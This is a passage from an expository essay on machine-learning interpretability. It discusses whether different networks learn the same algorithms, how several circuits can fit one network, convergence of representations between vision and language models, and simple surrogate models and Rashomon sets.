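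In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. To add 7 and 6, one can add their remainders separately. This gives a remainder of 1 for division by 3 and 3 for division by 5, and 13 is the only number in that range with both. Since 59 is prime, a network can't use exact remainders, but each circle provides similar, approximate information about the sum, and a few circles together leave only one answer.

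Any two mechanisms can be made to look alike by describing them vaguely enough. Clock and Pizza both "return the sum", but so would a table of all 3,481 pairs. The 2025 claim is more specific, because it implies that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. If the clock grew from 59 numbers to 3,481, the number of circles needed would only about double. McCracken and colleagues report that experiments agreed with this prediction.

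The networks in these studies had different architectures, so the common algorithm can't be peculiar to one design. But they all learned the same task by similar training, and the table shows that addition doesn't require this algorithm. The agreement is therefore evidence about what such training tends to produce. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on medical records, where the data are noisy and several inputs can substitute for one another.

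### Can one network have several explanations?

Comparing mechanisms is harder if researchers can't say which mechanism a single network has. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in 2025. Researchers often explain a network by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of interest, and then interpreting what it computes. The team trained networks on simple logical tasks, such as "exactly one of A and B is true", and kept them small enough that the team could check every candidate circuit.

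A network can compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true, in at least two ways. It could check whether A or B is true and rule out the case where both are, or it could check separately for A without B and B without A. Both methods give the same outputs for all four combinations of A and B, but their intermediate steps differ. Looking inside the network may not settle which method it uses. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour of the same network and many interpretations that fit the same circuit. Several algorithms also passed the usual tests of whether a network's internal states correspond to an algorithm's steps.

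Differences in data, architecture or training can't account for this disagreement, because the explanations were of the same network. They disagreed because the criteria were too weak to select one. The networks studied were tiny, and researchers can't check every circuit in a large one, but a larger network has more places to look for a circuit that fits. So if two teams find the same circuit in two networks, they should check whether they would also have found a different circuit if they had looked for it. Otherwise, they may agree only because they were looking for the same thing.

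### Do networks represent the world alike?

A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, and similar items usually get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable. In one test, they compared networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text. For each picture and its caption, they checked how many nearest neighbours (the items with the most similar lists) were the same in both networks. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

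A score of 0.16 is well above chance. If the test uses 10 neighbours out of 1,000 items, two unrelated networks will share about 1% of their neighbours. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get larger. When they corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

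This remaining agreement is more impressive than agreement between two boosted trees, because one network was trained on pictures and the other on words. But their data are not fully independent. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so both networks may reflect how people categorize the world. Many such networks also share an architecture, the transformer.

Other evidence points to differences. Parikh describes a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to be accurate while relying on different concepts. One recognized a tiger from its orange colour and stripes, another from concepts such as "hunter", and a third from its surroundings, such as jungle. The networks were similar in their early layers and differed more in the later ones. Feng and colleagues made the networks by adding small modules. Such modules are usually attached to a common network,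 and if these were, that could explain the similarity in the early layers. Because the training encouraged differences, the study doesn't show how often they arise in ordinary training. But it does show that accurate networks can recognize tigers in different ways. The classifier that relies on the jungle has a similar weakness to the one that relied on snow to recognize wolves.

### Simple models of complicated ones

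A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, trained to imitate a complicated one. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares the simplest surrogates with toy models in science, such as Schelling's checkerboard. Both leave out most of the detail so that people can see how a few important factors work. But a surrogate represents another model, whereas Schelling's model represents cities directly, as a detailed simulation of a city does. Páez thinks surrogates can help people without technical training understand how an opaque model works as a whole, as long as its inputs are things they recognize, such as income or age.

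A surrogate can be wrong even about the opaque model. A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguishes matching a model on the available examples from matching it on every input in the domain of interest. Suppose the theatre has a network that relies only on how many people come. The surrogate "as many coats as tickets" matches this network on every night in the records, but it uses the wrong input and doesn't match the network on the night of the storm.

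Rudin and colleagues would often use a simple model instead of an opaque one. If every complicated model has a simple one that behaves almost identically, a large Rashomon set of complicated models is likely to include some simple ones. In the FICO data, a decision tree with only seven end points was about 72 per cent accurate, roughly the same as the boosted trees. Anyone can read exactly how the tree makes its predictions, so no surrogate is needed to explain it. But being easy to read doesn't make its choice of variables more likely to explain correctly why people default.

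Researchers can also sometimes find all the good models when the models are simple. A program called TreeFARMS lists every small decision tree whose score, which combines error and size, is close to the best. Rudin and colleagues show 1,365 such trees for one dataset on reoffending. If every tree on a complete list used a certain variable, no small tree could score as well on those data without it. In the theatre example, a complete list would include a model that omits the tickets and another that omits the people, but none that omits both.
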